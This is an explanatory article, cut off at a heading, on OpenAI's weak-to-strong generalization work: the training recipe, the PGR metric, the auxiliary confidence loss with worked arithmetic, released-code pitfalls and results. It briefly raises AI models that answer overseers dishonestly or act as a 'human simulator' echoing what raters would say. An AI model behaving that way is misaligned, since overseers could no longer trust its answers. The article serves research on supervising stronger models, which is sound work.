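# The auxiliary confidence loss, bootstrapping and generative finetuning in weak-to-strong training

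## Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Weak-to-strong training means finetuning a large language model on labels produced by a smaller, less accurate model. Finetuning continues the training of a pretrained model, which has already learned general patterns from a huge body of text, on examples of one particular task. People usually write or check the labels for those examples, but here the weak model writes them, and many are wrong. The large model could in principle do the task more accurately than the weak model, and researchers want to know how much of that ability it keeps after finetuning and how to preserve more of it.

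This line of work began in December 2023 with *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper from OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI had formed the team that year to study how people might control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues trained large models from the GPT-4 family on labels from much smaller models. They tried three techniques for getting better results from these flawed labels: an auxiliary confidence loss, bootstrapping and generative finetuning.

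### The problem and its stand-in

Companies train assistants such as ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, and training reinforces the behaviour they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Burns and colleagues ask what happens when they cannot, for example when an assistant writes a million lines of complicated code. No human rater could reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. Some of their ratings would be wrong, and nobody would know which ones. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, calls people in this position "weak supervisors".

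No superhuman model was available to test, so the experiments use a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman one. Because the experimenters have the correct answers, they can measure how well the large model learns from flawed supervision. They can also repeat the test with any pair of models and any task, without recruiting human raters. However, a small model's mistakes may not resemble human mistakes, and the large model's pretraining text may already have included examples of people solving the same tasks.

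### The procedure

The recipe needs one labelled dataset and two pretrained models of different sizes.

1. Split the training data in half, keeping related examples, such as several candidate answers to one question, in the same half.
2. Finetune the small model on the first half with the true labels. This model is the weak supervisor.
3. Run the weak supervisor on the second half and record its predictions. These are the weak labels. They are soft if they are probabilities and hard if they are single answers.
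4. Finetune the large model on the second half, with the weak labels in place of the true ones. This model is the strong student.
5. Finetune another copy of the large model on true labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do on the task when nothing is wrong with its supervision.

The split in step 1 matters because a model usually does better on examples it has trained on than on new ones. If the supervisor labelled its own training data, the accuracy of those labels would overstate its ability.

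Step 4 in its plainest form, with nothing added, is naive finetuning, the baseline for every technique that follows. The student minimises the ordinary cross-entropy loss. For a yes-or-no task, if $y_w$ is the weak supervisor's probability of "yes" and $p$ is the student's, the loss on one example is

$$-\,y_w \log p \;-\; (1-y_w)\log(1-p).$$

For a fixed $y_w$, this is smallest when the student exactly reproduces the supervisor's probability ($p = y_w$), whatever the true label is.

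To score the result, Burns and colleagues define the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}.$$

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 30 points, and the student recovers 15 of them, so the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor, 1 if it matches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

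Since PGR is a ratio, it can rank two students differently from raw accuracy, as it did in a small image-recognition experiment by Burns and colleagues. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early neural network for classifying photographs, with 56.6% accuracy. The students were simple classifiers on top of two more capable vision models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/8, that had learned from images without any labels. The ResNet-50 student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 0.58. The ViT-B/8 student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 0.42. The ViT-B/8 student gained more points over AlexNet (7.6 against 4.1) but has the lower PGR because its ceiling was much higher. A PGR is therefore best read alongside the three accuracies used to calculate it, especially when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is narrow, because noise in any of them can then change the ratio substantially.

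The measure has remained in use. When the research group EleutherAI later repeated the experiment on open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), it used the same three models and the same formula.

### The three task settings

All of OpenAI's main experiments used base models (pretrained only) from the GPT-4 family. These models share an architecture and a pretraining dataset, and their pretraining compute spans seven orders of magnitude. Burns and colleagues use "GPT-2-level" supervisor to mean a small model from this family with roughly GPT-2's ability, because the family does not include GPT-2 or GPT-3.5.

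The first group of tasks consists of 22 public language datasets on subjects including ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and logical inference between sentences. The team turned each into a yes-or-no task. A multiple-choice question, for instance, becomes a set of question-and-answer pairs, and the model judges whether each answer is correct. They kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing scores 50%. The weak labels are soft, meaning they are probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. The team trained students for at most two passes over the data and stopped earlier based on accuracy against held-out weak labels, which requires no true answers.

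The chess setting uses puzzles from lichess.org. The model is given the moves that led to a position and has to generate the best next move, so it picks from many possible answers instead of two. Each weak label is a hard label, the single move to which the supervisor assigns the highest probability. The supervisors trained on 50,000 puzzles, the students on another 50,000, and the test set held 5,000. The pretraining data included complete chess games, in which players did not necessarily make the best moves.

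The last setting is the closest to commercial practice. A reward model predicts which of two replies a person would prefer, and RLHF then trains the assistant to score well with it. OpenAI used its own proprietary comparison data for ChatGPT. Each example contains a conversation $d$ and two candidate replies $c_1$ and $c_2$. The model gives each reply a score $s$, and its probability that the person preferred $c_2$ is

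$$\sigma\big(s(d,c_2) - s(d,c_1)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weak supervisor's value of this probability serves as the weak label. Burns and colleagues measured only how accurately the reward model predicts preferences. They did not go on to train an assistant against it.

### What naive finetuning achieves

The student outperformed its supervisor in almost every setting and for almost every pair of model sizes, without any special technique. The margin varied widely.

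The language datasets gave the best results. Even with very weak supervisors and students many orders of magnitude larger, naive finetuning recovered more than 20% of the gap, and often more than 50% for the largest students. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student. The paper's headline claim is that GPT-4 typically recovers about half the gap with a GPT-2-level supervisor. This is somewhat generous for the most extreme pairing, the smallest supervisor with the largest student, where the median across the datasets is about 25%.

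In chess, by contrast, PGR for a given supervisor fell as the student grew. It could exceed 40% when the gap between supervisor and student was small, but was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. Some large students even did worse after finetuning on a much weaker supervisor's moves than with no finetuning. In those cases the weak labels damaged an ability the students already had. PGR alone would not reveal this, because it compares the student with its supervisor and its ceiling, not with its own performance before finetuning.

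In reward modelling, the students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20% even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size. Burns and colleagues concluded that naive RLHF "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models. In the version of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* published at ICML (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024), they softened "will likely" to "may". The softer wording fits the evidence better, because the experiments used one company's preference data and left out the reinforcement-learning step. The 2024 version also suggests that recovery may have been low because judging which of two replies people prefer is not a salient task for a base model. Salience here means how easily a concept can be drawn out of the representations a model already has, though OpenAI never formally defined it.

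Preference data have remained difficult. In 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, ran the same kind of test on open-weight Qwen models, with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chat preferences and reached a PGR of at most 0.23. AI agents assigned to the problem found methods that scored up to 0.97, but when the researchers applied one of the agents' better ideas to a production model, the gain was within the noise. The shortfall also extends beyond preferences. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a persistent gap, across several years of work, between weakly supervised students and models trained on true labels.

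### Imitation and elicitation

A student may not beat its supervisor, because the loss is lowest when the student copies the weak labels, including the mistakes. Burns and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, a student that fitted the labels perfectly would have a PGR of zero. The danger is greatest when the mistakes follow a pattern. If a supervisor tends to mark long answers as correct, a capable student can learn that pattern as easily as the real task, and the labels give it no way to distinguish the two. Earlier theoretical work on alignment described a version of this failure with human supervisors, in which a "human simulator" outputs what a person would say instead of its own best prediction.

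A strong student may outperform its weak supervisor because of what it learned in pretraining. A large model that can write complicated code presumably already has some internal representation of whether code does what the user asked. The weak labels then only have to indicate which of the many things it can already represent is wanted, rather than teach it the task, and labels that are right most of the time may be enough for that. On this view, weak supervision elicits abilities the student already has, so the student can get hard examples right even where its supervisor got them wrong. In practice, OpenAI's students beat their supervisors but also reproduced some of their errors.

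Whether a student copies its supervisor's errors or improves on them seems to depend on how easily it can reproduce those errors. Burns and colleagues tested this by training simple classifiers on a model's internal activations for a set of science questions. The weak supervisors used only some of the features and the students used more, so a student could always copy its supervisor exactly. These students improved little on their supervisors. The team then randomly flipped enough correct labels to match the supervisors' accuracy. Students trained on those labels were far more accurate than the labels themselves, since random errors have no pattern to learn and largely cancel out.

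In a harsher version, which used the full language tasks, the team added a sentence to every prompt stating the weak supervisor's answer, so the strong model could easily copy it. The average PGR for naive finetuning dropped from about 0.2 to 0.002. This is troubling for the analogy with human supervision. A future model that has read enormous amounts of human writing will probably be very good at predicting a human rater's answers, including the mistakes, whereas nobody had trained OpenAI's large models to predict small ones.

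Later theoretical work has reached similar conclusions by other routes. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits the parts of its supervisor's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the most accurate supervisor is not always the best one for a given student. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, for regression and under certain assumptions, the student can outperform its teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree. It also warns against training too long on weak labels. Researchers still do not agree on why the gain occurs. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups earlier explanations by whether they assume that the student has more capacity than the teacher, is regularised differently or stops training early, and then considers a student with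 none of these advantages.

### Three techniques for doing better

Each of OpenAI's three techniques tries to tip the balance from imitation towards elicitation.

The auxiliary confidence loss adds a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the weak label. It was OpenAI's best method on the language datasets. Bootstrapping uses a chain of increasingly large models, each trained on labels from the one before, so that the gap at each step is small. It did best on chess, where large gaps had done the most harm. Generative finetuning first trains the student to predict the text of the task data, without the labels, to try to make the task more salient before the student trains on the weak labels. It gave the best results in reward modelling.

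None of the three techniques worked consistently across all three settings. OpenAI conceded in its announcement that the confidence method "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data", the setting most like the problem the team wanted to solve. Burns and colleagues presented the techniques as proofs of concept "rather than practical solutions we recommend deploying today".

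## How to train with the auxiliary confidence loss

The auxiliary confidence loss mixes the student's own current answer into the training target, so the student is trained less strongly to match the weak labels than in naive finetuning. The rest of the procedure stays the same, and the loss requires no true labels.

### The loss in two forms

As before, $p$ is the student's probability of "yes" and $y_w$ is the weak label. The student's hardened prediction $h$ is 1 if $p$ is above a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. $\text{CE}(p, y)$ is the ordinary cross-entropy of $p$ against any target $y$, not just the weak label.

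Burns and colleagues define the confidence loss as a weighted sum of two cross-entropies:

$$L_{\text{conf}} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(p, y_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(p, h).$$

The first term is the naive loss. The second is small when the student is confident in its current answer, whichever answer that is. The weight $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, and setting it to 0 gives naive finetuning.

They also write the loss as one cross-entropy with a mixed target:

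$$L_{\text{conf}} = \text{CE}\big(p,\; (1-\alpha)\,y_w + \alpha\,h\big).$$

The two forms are equal because cross-entropy is linear in its target. In the weighted sum, the coefficients of $-\log p$ are $(1-\alpha)y_w$ and $\alpha h$, which add up to the mixed target. The coefficients of $-\log(1-p)$ are $(1-\alpha)(1-y_w)$ and $\alpha(1-h)$, which add up to one minus the mixed target, so the weighted sum equals the cross-entropy in the second form.

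The second form is easier to program, since any cross-entropy function that accepts probabilities as targets can compute it. It also makes the method easy to picture. At every training step, the program moves the weak label toward the student's latest answer and then trains on the adjusted label.

### A worked example

Suppose the weak label gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student gives it 0.8, and the threshold is 0.6. The student's probability is above the threshold, so the hardened prediction is 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the target is $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.65$. With $\alpha = 0.75$, it is $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825$.

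The loss affects the student through its gradient with respect to the logit, the number the model outputs before the function $\sigma$ turns it into a probability. For cross-entropy, this gradient is the prediction minus the target. Training moves the logit in the opposite direction to the gradient, so a positive gradient lowers the student's probability of "yes" and a negative one raises it.

| Weight | Target | Gradient on the logit | Effect on the student's "yes" |
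|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0$ (naive finetuning) | 0.3 | 0.5 | strong pull down |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.65 | 0.15 | weak pull down |
| $\alpha = 0.75$ | 0.825 | −0.025 | slight push up |

At $\alpha = 0.5$ the student still loses some confidence, but its confidence stops falling at 0.65, so its answer is still "yes". At $\alpha = 0.75$ it becomes slightly more confident in "yes", even though its supervisor's answer is "no".

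The calculation treats the hardened prediction $h$ as a constant. This does not affect the result, because small changes in $p$ do not change $h$ except at the threshold, where it jumps. If updates from other examples moved this student's probability from 0.8 to just under 0.6, $h$ would become 0, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ the target would drop from 0.65 to 0.15.

The loss also affects training when the student and supervisor agree. If the weak label were 0.7 instead of 0.3, naive finetuning would pull the student down from 0.8 to 0.7, matching the supervisor's lower confidence. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the target is 0.85, so the student becomes more confident.

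Soft weak labels, which OpenAI used for the language datasets, suit this loss better than hard ones. With a hard label of 0 and $\alpha = 0.5$, a student that predicts "yes" gets a target of 0.5, so every disagreement trains it to give both answers equal probability.

### Why the weight starts at zero

A large $\alpha$ can lock in a student's mistakes as easily as its correct answers. The arithmetic for one example with the threshold fixed at 0.5 shows when this happens.

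If the student currently predicts "yes", its target is $(1-\alpha)y_w + \alpha$, which is at least $\alpha$ because the weak label $y_w$ cannot be below 0. If the student predicts "no", the target is $(1-\alpha)y_w$, which is at most $1-\alpha$. Once $\alpha$ reaches 0.5, the target is therefore never on the opposite side of 0.5 from the student's current answer, however confident the supervisor is. That example alone can change the student's confidence but cannot reverse its answer.

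Below 0.5 the supervisor can still win. A weak label overturns a "yes" when $(1-\alpha)y_w + \alpha < 0.5$, or

$$y_w < \frac{0.5-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

| $\alpha$ | A weak label overturns the student's "yes" if it is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 0.375 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 or more | no value is low enough |

The same holds in mirror image for a "no": at $\alpha = 0.2$, a weak label above 0.625 overturns it.

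At the start of training, the student has not yet learned which question the labels answer, and its predictions may be little better than guesses. Giving those guesses full weight would protect them from correction. Burns and colleagues therefore increase $\alpha$ linearly from 0 to its final value over the first 20% of training. Early on, the weak labels can overturn almost any of the student's answers, so the student can learn the task from them. As $\alpha$ grows, only confident weak labels can do so. With a final value of 0.5, $\alpha$ passes 0.2 after 8% of training. With a final value of 0.75, it passes 0.5 after about 13%, and from then on the weak labels can no longer overturn the student's answers.

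The protection is only partial in a real run. All examples share the same model parameters, so what the student learns from one can change its answer on another. The threshold also changes from batch to batch.

### Settings for each training step

For the language datasets, one step of training works as follows.

1. Run the student on a batch of 32 examples and record its probabilities.
2. Set the threshold $t$ so that exactly half of the probabilities are above it.
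3. Round each probability to 1 or 0 at that threshold.
4. Compute the current weight, $\alpha = \alpha_{\max} \times \min(s/0.2,\, 1)$, where $s$ is the fraction of training already completed.
5. Mix the weak labels with the rounded predictions, treat the result as a constant, and update the student with ordinary cross-entropy.

Burns and colleagues set the final weight of the confidence loss, $\alpha_{\max}$, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for all others. They tuned the settings of their methods only on models smaller than the full GPT-4 and on 8 of the 22 datasets. OpenAI has not published the sizes of its models, so someone using another model family can't tell at what parameter count to switch to 0.75. The more cautious starting point is 0.5, which EleutherAI also used.

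With a fixed threshold of 0.5, nothing would stop a student from drifting towards a single answer. If it said "yes" to everything, every hardened prediction would be 1, and at $\alpha \geq 0.5$ every target would support "yes". Setting the threshold to the median of the student's predictions in the batch prevents this, since half of the hardened predictions are then always "no". This rule also builds into training the fact that the datasets are balanced between the two answers.

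The balancing rule can produce a target that contradicts both models. Suppose a batch's threshold is 0.6, the student's probability on one example is 0.55 and the weak label is 0.7. Both models lean towards "yes", but the hardened prediction is 0, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ the target is 0.35. Even a perfect student would have about two of its 32 hardened predictions wrong on average, because a random batch of 32 from balanced data rarely contains exactly 16 positives. Burns and colleagues report that balancing had a small or neutral effect for most datasets and pairs of models, but made a significant improvement in a few settings.

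**Unbalanced classes.** If 20% of the true answers are "yes", a threshold at the median of the batch marks half the examples as "yes", which is far too many. Burns and colleagues advise calculating the expected share from the weak supervisor's predictions instead. If the weak labels average 0.2, the threshold goes at the 80th percentile of the student's probabilities, so that only the top fifth count as "yes". This works well only if the supervisor's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the examples to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are "yes". OpenAI's weak labels were usually calibrated. A supervisor that predicts "yes" too often would bias the student through the threshold as well as through the labels.

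The threshold is the median of the predictions in a batch, so each batch needs several examples. In a batch of one, the only prediction is the median and can't be above it, so the hardened prediction is always 0. People can cause this problem by accident because they often save memory by processing a batch in pieces and adding up the gradients. If the program computes the loss separately for each piece, it also computes a separate threshold for each.

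OpenAI's code collects the student's outputs for the whole batch before it computes the loss, which gives the right threshold but keeps the intermediate values for all 32 examples in memory. EleutherAI processed one example at a time and set the threshold to the median of the student's 32 most recent predictions. This saves memory, but some of the predictions come from slightly older versions of the student.

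OpenAI's early-stopping rule uses accuracy on held-out weak labels, which is not well suited to a loss that encourages disagreement, because a student scores worse when it correctly disagrees with its supervisor. The training loss is no better a guide, since it can fall just because the student has become more confident in its answers, whether or not they are correct.

### Why it does not carry over to free text

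The formula assumes a short list of possible answers whose shares are roughly known. Burns and colleagues consider the balancing step practical only for classification with few classes. A model that writes text chooses each token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The share of each token in a batch isn't known, and no single threshold divides the tokens into halves.

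Even without the balancing, another problem would remain. In ordinary finetuning on text, the student predicts each token from the supervisor's previous tokens. If the supervisor's answer begins with a mistake, the student's most confident next token may be the best continuation of that mistake. Its confidence is then weak evidence that the whole answer is correct.

One way to keep the loss is to turn the task into yes-or-no judgements of proposed answers, as OpenAI did with its multiple-choice datasets. However, this trains a model to check answers rather than write them.

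Preference data already have this yes-or-no form, so the format does not explain why the method failed there.

### OpenAI's released code

OpenAI's official code is in the GitHub repository `openai/weak-to-strong`. Burns and colleagues describe it there as "not well tested" and warn that its settings differ from the paper's. In their experience, it gives qualitatively similar results to the paper's with large gaps in model size and several random seeds. The code covers yes-or-no tasks, with open models from the GPT-2 and Qwen families as supervisors and students.

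The confidence loss is the option called `logconf`. Someone who runs it unchanged is not using the paper's recipe.

| Setting | Paper | Released `logconf` code |
|---|---|---|
| Final weight | 0.75 for the largest students, otherwise 0.5 | 0.5 for every student |
| Warm-up | straight line over the first 20% of training | slow rise to 0.05 over the first 10%, then a jump to 0.5 |
| Share of hardened "yes" predictions | half of each batch | the average weak label in the batch |
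| Starting weights of the output layer | the pretrained model's weights for the tokens "0" and "1" | zeros |
| Stopping | early, by accuracy on held-out weak labels | after a fixed number of passes |

The jump in the warm-up looks like a mistake. During warm-up, the code multiplies the final weight by the fraction of the whole run completed, but a smooth rise requires the fraction of the warm-up completed. A student that trains on 10,000 examples for two passes, in batches of 32, takes 625 steps. Its weight is just under 0.05 at step 62 and 0.5 at step 63. By the earlier calculation, a weak label of 0.4 can overturn a "yes" at step 62, but no weak label can at step 63. Replacing the multiplier with `min(step_frac / warmup_frac, 1.0)` makes the weight rise linearly during warm-up, and setting `warmup_frac` to 0.2 then matches the paper.

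The auxiliary loss needs some warm-up because the student's output layer starts at zero, which makes its first probability exactly 0.5 for every example. The code resolves ties in favour of "no", so the hardened prediction is "no" for the entire first batch. This does no harm only because the auxiliary loss has a weight of 0 at that step.

The code's threshold, by contrast, is an improvement for general use. It follows the paper's advice for unbalanced data and adjusts to batches that happen to contain more of one class.

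The main script, `sweep.py`, can also cause problems. It trains supervisors, ceilings and students in one run and applies the chosen loss to all of them, but it looks for weak labels from supervisors trained with ordinary cross-entropy. A first sweep with `logconf` therefore fails when it reaches the students. If an ordinary sweep has already produced the labels, the `logconf` sweep runs, but it adds a second set of ceilings trained with the confidence loss. The plotting notebook then averages the two sets, which distorts every PGR. It is safer to run the ordinary sweep first and then train only the confidence-loss students with `train_simple.py`.

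The 2023 repository specifies library versions from that time, including PyTorch 2.1 and Transformers 4.36. The smaller models need only modest hardware. *Getting started with AI alignment research*, a LessWrong forum guide to reproducing the experiments, used a single rented graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory.

For quick trials, the code can also freeze the pretrained model and train only the output layer, a method known as linear probing. Burns and colleagues used linear probes to try out ideas with little compute, and first saw gains from the confidence loss that way. Some of their other losses helped in linear probing but not in full finetuning, so a gain with probes may not carry over.

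### Where the loss came from

The ingredients are older than weak-to-strong training. Burns and colleagues trace them to work on learning from few labels or unreliable ones.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" describes the auxiliary confidence loss as closely related to conditional entropy minimisation (Grandvalet and Bengio, 2004). Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. For a yes-or-no answer, it is highest at a probability of 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. Adding entropy to the loss pushes a model towards firm answers, even on examples without labels.

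Burns and colleagues cite Lee (2013) for self-training, in which a model uses its own predictions as labels. The confidence loss uses the student's hardened predictions in the same way, although the weak label always has some influence. They also cite later work that found self-training can reduce the bias a student inherits from its supervisor.

The mixed target resembles the one Reed and colleagues (2014) used for data with wrong labels, which blends each given label with the model's own prediction. Their technique is also called bootstrapping, so Burns and colleagues call the second form of their loss a "self-bootstrapping loss". This loss is unrelated to the other technique Burns and colleagues call bootstrapping, which uses a chain of increasingly large models.

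Most research on wrong labels deals with random errors, but a weak supervisor's errors are not random. Methods that work for random errors may therefore fail in weak-to-strong training, and several have failed.

### Variants that OpenAI ranked lower

Burns and colleagues tried several other losses in preliminary experiments. They did not tune each one fully, so the ranking is provisional.

The entropy and squared-distance losses reward confidence directly, without rounding. The first penalises entropy, and the second is $-(p-0.5)^2$, which falls as the probability moves away from 0.5. Both helped in early linear-probe experiments but generally did worse than the main loss in full finetuning. They also gave negative results on highly unbalanced data and when the team left out the balancing step.

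In both the 2023 and 2024 versions of their paper, Burns and colleagues write the entropy loss as $p \log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$. This has the wrong sign for its stated purpose. It is lowest at $p = 0.5$, so minimising it would make the student less confident. Each term needs a minus sign in front of it.

The entropy loss replaces the hardened prediction in the main loss's mixed target with the student's unrounded probability. EleutherAI shows that the added term then becomes exactly the student's entropy. The gradient has to flow through the target as well as the prediction. If the program treats the target as a constant, as it does in the main loss, the added term has a gradient of $p - p = 0$ and only shrinks the effect of the weak label.

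Rounding changes which examples receive the strongest push. The table shows how strongly each added term pushes the logit up, before multiplying by $\alpha$, when the student leans towards "yes" and the threshold is 0.5.

| Student's probability | Hardened prediction | Entropy | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

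The hardened prediction pushes hardest on answers near the threshold, where the other two losses have almost no effect. This may be why it worked better, since a weak label would otherwise most easily reverse a prediction that only slightly favors one answer. The main loss also depends on a sensible threshold because the examples it pushes hardest are the ones it is most likely to put on the wrong side.

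**Product of probabilities.** To get the target, this loss multiplies the student's probability for each answer by the supervisor's and rescales the products to sum to 1. If the student's probability for "yes" is 0.8 and the weak label's is 0.3, the products are 0.24 for "yes" and 0.14 for "no", so the target for "yes" is $0.24/0.38 \approx 0.63$, close to the 0.65 from the main loss at $\alpha = 0.5$.

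The similarity does not last over repeated steps. Multiplying by a weak label below 0.5 always gives a target below the student's current probability, so on a single example the product loss keeps moving the student towards its supervisor's answer. It can slow this movement but not stop it. For a student at 0.99, the gradient is about 0.01, compared with 0.69 under naive finetuning.

In early tests on two language tasks, the product loss consistently beat naive finetuning but did much worse than the main confidence loss. Replacing the product with a geometric mean did not improve results, probably because the student's probability on a single example then stops changing only when it equals the weak label, as in naive finetuning.

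The product loss does have the practical advantage of using no threshold, so each target depends on a single example and batch size does not matter. Burns and colleagues suggest that it could perhaps be adapted to tasks where the model generates text. The released code includes it as the option `product`.

Generalised cross-entropy, a loss that Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) designed to withstand wrong labels, did no better than ordinary cross-entropy. Adding random noise to the weak labels made the students copy their supervisors less closely, especially early in training, but did not make them more accurate.

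In another experiment, the strong model rephrased each input, and an extra consistency loss term penalised the student for answering the two versions differently. This did not improve results on the language datasets the team selected.

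## What the confidence loss achieved in OpenAI's experiments

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the auxiliary confidence loss raised the median PGR across the 22 language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. If a supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, raising PGR from 25% to 80% raises the student's score from 67.5% to 84%. Burns and colleagues report that on many datasets the student recovered nearly all of the strong model's performance, even with the smallest supervisors.

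The 80% figure comes from one extreme pairing, in which the student had about seven orders of magnitude more pretraining compute than its supervisor. With smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than naive finetuning.

### Where the loss helped and where it did not

The confidence loss helped little, or did harm, when the supervisor and student were close in size. It also failed on some datasets with inverse scaling, where larger models score worse than smaller ones even after training on true labels.

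The dependence on size makes sense for a yes-or-no task. When student and supervisor disagree, exactly one of them is right. The confidence loss helps the student keep its own answer in these cases, so it should help only if the student is right in more than half of them, meaning it is more accurate than the supervisor. A student barely larger than its supervisor has little accuracy advantage to preserve, and the loss also makes the student's mistakes harder for the weak labels to correct.

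The loss greatly improved results on most of the language datasets. The paper's appendix reports a "small or neutral effect" for most datasets, but that refers only to the balancing step.

Burns and colleagues give the results for individual datasets and model sizes only as plots, and they replace the datasets' names with numbers for confidentiality. Readers can see that the loss failed on some datasets but not which ones. If another team tries to replicate the work and the loss fails on a sentiment dataset, for example, they can't check whether OpenAI saw the same failure.

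The OpenAI team kept the full GPT-4 model and 14 of the 22 datasets out of the tuning, to avoid choosing settings that worked only on their own tests. The headline result is more credible because its student, the full GPT-4 model, is one they had not tuned on.

However, this precaution was incomplete because the median covers all 22 datasets, including the 8 used for tuning, and the team compared students with the true labels many times while developing its methods. The paper also does not explain how the team chose the higher final weight for the largest students.

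The 2024 version of the paper gives the same numbers, but Burns and colleagues dropped the word "typically" from the claim that GPT-4 recovers nearly 80% of the gap when supervised by a GPT-2-level model. The original wording was better, because the 80% is a median and about half of the datasets fell below it.

**Comparison with prompting.** On seven of the datasets, the team also tested weak labels without finetuning, by putting five weakly labeled examples in the student's prompt and asking it to judge a new one. Prompting worked poorly for smaller students but matched or beat naive finetuning for the largest. Finetuning with the confidence loss still generally did better than prompting.

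On many tasks, prompting the largest models with five correctly labelled examples worked nearly as well as finetuning them on true labels. So the knowledge these tasks require was fairly easy to draw out of the largest models, which also gained the most from the confidence loss. The pretraining text may have included many of these tasks, so an 80% recovery may not carry over to abilities that people never demonstrate in that text.

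### Overfitting to the weak labels

In OpenAI's experiments on reward-modelling data, students close in size to their supervisors typically kept improving throughout training. Much larger students improved at first, then began to lose accuracy well before the end of their only pass through the data. Models usually overfit by memorising examples they have seen several times, but these students had not seen any example twice, so memorising individual examples cannot explain the drop. Burns and colleagues conclude that the students were learning the supervisor's errors, and they found the same phenomenon on the language datasets.

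To measure how much PGR a student loses by stopping at the wrong time, the researchers looked back over each training run and picked the point at which the student was most accurate on the true labels. They acknowledge that this is cheating, since a real application would have no true labels to check.

| Setting | Loss | Best stopping point compared with | Gain in PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward modelling | naive | end of training | about 5 points |
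| Language datasets | naive | end of training | 15 points |
| Language datasets | naive | stopping by accuracy on weak labels | 10 points |
| Language datasets, large gaps only | naive | stopping by accuracy on weak labels | 15 points |
| Language datasets, large gaps only | confidence | stopping by accuracy on weak labels | about 5 points |

These gains may be slightly overstated, because the best of a series of noisy measurements is partly the result of luck. That luck should affect both losses, so it probably does not explain the difference between 15 points and 5. When the student is much larger than its supervisor, the confidence loss makes the choice of stopping point matter far less.

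The confidence loss seems to do more than reduce overfitting late in training. Stopping training at the best point would raise naive finetuning from about 25% to roughly 40%, which is still only half of what the confidence loss achieved. This estimate is crude, because the 15-point gain is for all the large gaps and the 25% is for only the largest.

Unlike the confidence loss, general methods for limiting overfitting gave no significant improvement over naive finetuning. The team tried stronger weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small; dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training; LoRA, which restricts finetuning to a simple, low-rank change in each layer; and averaging the student's parameters over the course of training. These were preliminary experiments without full tuning, but they suggest that constraining the student is not enough by itself.

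### Agreement with the supervisor

Student-supervisor agreement is the share of test examples on which the two give the same answer. A perfect student would agree with its supervisor only when the supervisor was right, so its agreement would equal the supervisor's accuracy. With naive finetuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than that, which means the students were copying errors. Burns and colleagues found high agreement for students of every size on the language datasets, chess and reward modelling.

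The confidence loss lowered agreement significantly on the language datasets, mainly on examples where the supervisor was wrong. A little algebra shows what this does to accuracy. Let $w$ be the supervisor's accuracy, $a$ the share of its correct answers that the student also gives, and $b$ the share of its mistakes that the student repeats. On a yes-or-no task,

$$\text{agreement} = wa + (1-w)b,$$

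$$\text{student accuracy} = wa + (1-w)(1-b).$$

The second formula holds because a student that rejects a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question must give the right one. The table uses invented numbers, with a supervisor accuracy of 60% and a ceiling of 90%.

| | Student repeats 60% of mistakes | Student repeats 30% of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the supervisor's correct answers kept | 90% | 90% |
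| Agreement | 78% | 66% |
| Student accuracy | 70% | 82% |
| PGR | 33% | 73% |

The confidence loss helped because the students mostly stopped repeating their supervisors' wrong answers while keeping most of the right ones. Lower agreement is not good in itself, since a student that answered at random would agree with its supervisor only half the time and would be useless.

In a handful of the most successful settings, the student's agreement with its supervisor fell below its accuracy. Those students fitted the true labels, which they had never seen, better than the weak labels they had trained on. Subtracting the first formula from the second gives $(1-w)(1-2b)$, which is positive only when $b$ is less than one half, so these students repeated fewer than half of their supervisors' mistakes.

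These results fit the idea behind the loss but don't independently prove it, because on a yes-or-no task, a student that repeats fewer of the supervisor's mistakes necessarily gets more of those examples right. The agreement figures show where the extra accuracy came from, but not which part of the loss produced it.

### Why larger students copy fewer errors

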